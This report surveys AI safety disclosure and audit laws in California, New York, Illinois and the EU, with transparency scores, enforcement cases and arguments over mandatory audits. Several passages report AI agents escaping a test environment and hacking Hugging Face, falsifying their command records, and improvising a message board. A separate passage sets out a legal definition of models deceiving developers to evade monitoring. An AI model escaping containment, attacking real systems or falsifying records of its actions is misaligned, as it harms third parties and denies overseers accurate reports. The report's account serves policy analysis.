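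Even a timely and competent audit achieves little if the company ignores it. Miranda Bogen, who used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta, argues that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe and wants audits that can change what companies do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Apollo likewise warns that embedded evaluations may accomplish little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The accord assigns follow-up to a committee of the company's own board. A simple addition would be for each company to publish the auditor's recommendations and say which it had adopted, as OpenAI did after METR's review of gpt-oss.

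## Disclosure and audit laws in the United States and the European Union

The White House accord creates no legal duties, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents. Illinois will also require yearly audits starting in 2028. The European Union regulates many of the same companies under its AI Act. Before these laws, companies mostly decided for themselves what to disclose.

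### What companies disclosed when they had a choice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, which has 100 indicators: 34 cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it. Several concern problems that outsiders have struggled to investigate. For example, a company can earn points for disclosing a default system prompt, keeping a public log of changes, or stating how much it compresses the model it serves to customers.

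Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked each company for a report on its practices, but had to gather the information themselves for six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 36.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and are affected by them. Most published some risk tests, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. IBM's score suggests that much fuller disclosure is possible, though IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand it. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that focus on business customers earned about five times as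 many points for disclosing a model's resources as the other nine did.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The drop probably overstates how much less companies disclosed, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025, only nine were unchanged, and the team had deliberately made some stricter. Cases where a company stopped publishing specific information are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also earn points on the index for disclosing information whether or not anyone has checked it.

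### Whom the laws cover

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It succeeded SB 1047, a more ambitious safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach". Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), became the model for New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

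All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's edited photographs therefore fall outside the main duties.

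The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". This term is broader than its American counterpart and includes serious effects on public health and fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

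| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois | AI Act and code, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers above 10^26 operations, mostly those with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations |
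| **What they publish** | A safety plan, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| **What they report** | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Same incidents, within 72 hours | Same incidents, within 72 hours | Serious incidents, without undue delay; the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
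| **Who checks** | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new state office | An independent auditor each year, and the attorney general | The European Commission; under the code, also outside evaluators |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

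The information on New York's penalties comes from BillTrack50, which tracks legislation. All three states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Maximum penalties are much higher in the European Union than in the three states. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the European Union, but at most $1 million for a first violation in any of the states. A state could penalise several violations at once, but a large developer would probably still worry more about the publicity than the money.

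### Publishing a plan, following it and letting someone check

SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages models that it uses only internally. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York requires an identical framework, though the wording differs slightly. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one.

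The duty to follow the plan lets a state enforce what used to be a voluntary promise. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had found that its upcoming model Astra crossed a critical threshold for hacking, and had paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were in place. A large developer whose model crossed a threshold in its published plan could now face a penalty in California if it ignored the measures it had promised.

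Under SB 53, developers still write their own plans and can weaken them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, has warned that many frontier developers are quietly walking back safety commitments, according to the broadcaster KQED. SB 53 makes such changes harder to hide, because developers must publish any material change to their plans, with a justification, within 30 days.

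California and New York do not require an outside party to check that a developer followed its plan. A developer has to describe how it uses outside assessors and say how much they were involved in testing each new model, so it could apparently comply by reporting that they were not involved. California also receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, usually every three months. Employees who work on these risks can report a violation to the attorney general and, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, can sue an employer that retaliates against them.

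Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor can see all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read this material on the premises and take no notes. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

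The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with the law's rules on safety plans and public statements, describe material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit does not cover the duty to report incidents. The auditor also need not decide whether the safety plan is good enough, so a company could pass by following a weak plan.

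Suppose a developer promises in its plan to run a weapons filter on every product, but one product doesn't have it. In California, the attorney general would probably learn of this only if the company, an employee or a journalist revealed it. An Illinois auditor could ask for the list of products and the filter's logs.

In Europe, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. The code adds checks by outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. Signatories must give qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to AVERI, the auditing institute, as cited in MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. The European system therefore has stronger inspection powers than any of the three states, but no yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois.

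### Would OpenAI have had to report the July incident?

OpenAI connected the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents on 20 July 2026. Goyal and colleagues write that the incident did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico for the same conclusion. LawAI, a legal research group, writes that whether it did "seems far from clear".

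The three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. It has to be one of these:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

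OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but there are no reports that anyone was hurt or that the damage came near $1 billion, so deception is the remaining ground. The deception part of the definition excludes behaviour during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Goyal and colleagues and the news site Mission Local summarise the law as covering only behaviour outside an evaluation, which makes the exclusion sound wider than it is. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI.

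Some agents also falsified their command records, which is some evidence of deception. But the known cases were small trials, and OpenAI could argue that they did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. It is reasonable to think the law did not require a report, but its text does not settle the question, and no court has ruled on it.

| Law | In force in July? | Who would get the report | Deadline, counting from 20 July | Was a report required? |
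|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | California's Office of Emergency Services | 4 August | Probably not |
| RAISE Act | No | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 23 July | No; the same definition will apply from 2027 |
| SB 315 | No | Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | 23 July | No; the same definition will apply from 2027 |
| AI Act and code | Yes, but without fines until August | The European Commission's AI Office | 25 July under the code | Disputed |

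The code of practice fits the incident better than the state laws. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and it expressly includes cyberattacks. But the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI had never released the main model involved.

New York's definition was also wider before the state amended the RAISE Act to align it with California's law. According to the National Law Review, the earlier version covered critical failures of technical or administrative controls and unauthorised use of a model. The July incident would have fitted that wording much better, though the state might still have had to show an increased risk of critical harm.

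California's Office of Emergency Services defends the narrower approach, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Reports of minor faults could easily overwhelm a state office. But LawAI argues that observing real incidents helps governments prepare for later ones, and a duty limited mostly to deaths and injuries gives them little warning. A duty to report near misses, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised in May, might have alerted the state two months before the attack.

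California would have learned little in July even from a mandatory report, which would have needed only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, before any of the deadlines in the table. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the public will get only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

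MINT Lab reports that Michael Chen, AI science adviser to California's Office of Emergency Services, called for a "third-party deep dive" into the evidence that OpenAI's models had learned bad behaviour during training. Under SB 53, the office can receive reports but cannot order such an investigation.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent complaint under SB 53. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards required by OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking ability, and the group read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or sabotages work.

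OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests had not found that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), an article on the small AI news site Intelligibberish, quotes Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, who criticised OpenAI for not updating the framework before the release.

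SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but makes no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework required, and a vague framework gives a developer more room to defend itself. OpenAI could have avoided much of this dispute by publishing its narrower reading before the release. No penalty is publicly known to have followed.

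Other authorities have used older powers. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on public nuisance law. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

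The commission is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can act without a death, an injury or a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It can compare a company's statements to customers with its records. But this power doesn't set a standard for how developers should test or contain a model. Neither company has been found to have broken the law.

European officials have moved more slowly. By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

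Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this testing. The argument has a sound basis in the text, since lawmakers wanted companies to be able to experiment before selling a product. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked a real company. Still, OpenAI had intended to keep the test isolated, so a court might not count the escape as real-world testing.

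The Commission could instead look at models already on sale. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the exemption would be much harder to claim for that model if Europeans could already buy it. If the exemption covers the whole incident, the EU's strictest rules would apply to a model that customers use through filters but not to a more dangerous model that a company tests without filters.

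### Whether the law should require audits

The case for required audits starts with the gaps in voluntary disclosure. A company that judges its own compliance with a plan it has published has a reason to resolve doubts in its favour. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check large companies' books, and points out that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. The example also weakens the comparison, because Andersen approved the accounts even though it had a reputation to lose.

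A legally required audit has one clear advantage over a voluntary one: the company can't cancel it after a bad result. But in Illinois, the company can still hire a more agreeable auditor the following year. According to MINT Lab, Brundage has suggested a rule under which companies "can pay but not select" their auditors.

Cost is a weak objection for companies this large. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that SB 315 would cover, the limited audits that Brundage and colleagues describe would start at about 0.1 per cent of revenue, and the moderate audits at about 0.2 per cent. Staff time and legal work would add to the cost, but the law exempts the start-ups that would struggle to pay it.

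Developers also worry about revealing their secrets. AVERI and Google tested a possible solution in summer 2026, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. As MINT Lab explains, the two sides agreed on the code that a secure part of Google's cloud would run. They sent in the model and the test questions in encrypted form, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers. This kept the questions from Google and the weights from AVERI. The encryption added less than 5 per cent to the computing, though legal agreements and code review took much more effort.

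This was a promising trial, but AVERI could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services helped verify that the system was secure. The public also got no safety score, since AVERI gave its findings to Google confidentially. The method protects both sides' secrets during a test of one model, but an Illinois audit would need much more, including decision records and interviews.

A more serious objection is that current standards are weak. During the Illinois debate, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to the newspaper group CNHI. Lawmakers then added requirements for auditors' competence and experience. TechNet, an industry association, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

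That objection is partly right. An auditor can check fairly objectively whether a company ran a promised test, but deciding whether it adequately "managed" a risk requires judgement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very difficult to build. SB 315 refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist yet for frontier AI. The delay until 2028 gives auditors and officials about a year after the law takes effect to develop them.

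Weak standards could turn audits into a formality. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Bogen says that outside evaluation needs measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to others, and a duty to fix problems. Illinois law only partly meets these conditions. The auditor must describe deviations and recommend improvements where needed, and the company must publish the findings, but the company has no separate duty to adopt the recommendations. The attorney general can still act if a deviation broke the law.

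Companies also object to following different rules in every state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common model taking shape. The second description is more accurate for safety plans and incidents, because the definitions match and a company that reports within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day limit.

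State rules for auditors may diverge more. The Transparency Coalition reports that a new California law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits, while a companion law, SB 813, starts work on standards. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. An auditor might eventually need approval from several states to examine one company. The states could avoid this by recognising each other's approvals, much as they have copied each other's definitions.

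### Federal proposals

A federal law could replace these overlapping state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would require frontier developers to admit outside evaluators into their development process. Rubio-Licht cites a September Politico report that OpenAI supports the proposal. The act would bring evaluators in earlier than an annual compliance audit does, and they might notice unsafe testing before an incident like July's.

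Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have separately discussed an industry body that would test models before release. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. Such a body could hire specialists faster than a government department, but if the companies control its budget and standards, it would have the same conflicts of interest as an auditor they choose themselves.

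In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals. Any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July, he blamed Congress's inaction on members "captive to special interests", according to Capitol News Illinois.

A federal law could strengthen or weaken oversight, depending on its details. Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress leaves the state laws in place, California can let developers satisfy its incident-reporting rules by meeting an equally strict federal standard. Illinois has a similar arrangement, but only for a federal standard that also requires independent audits.
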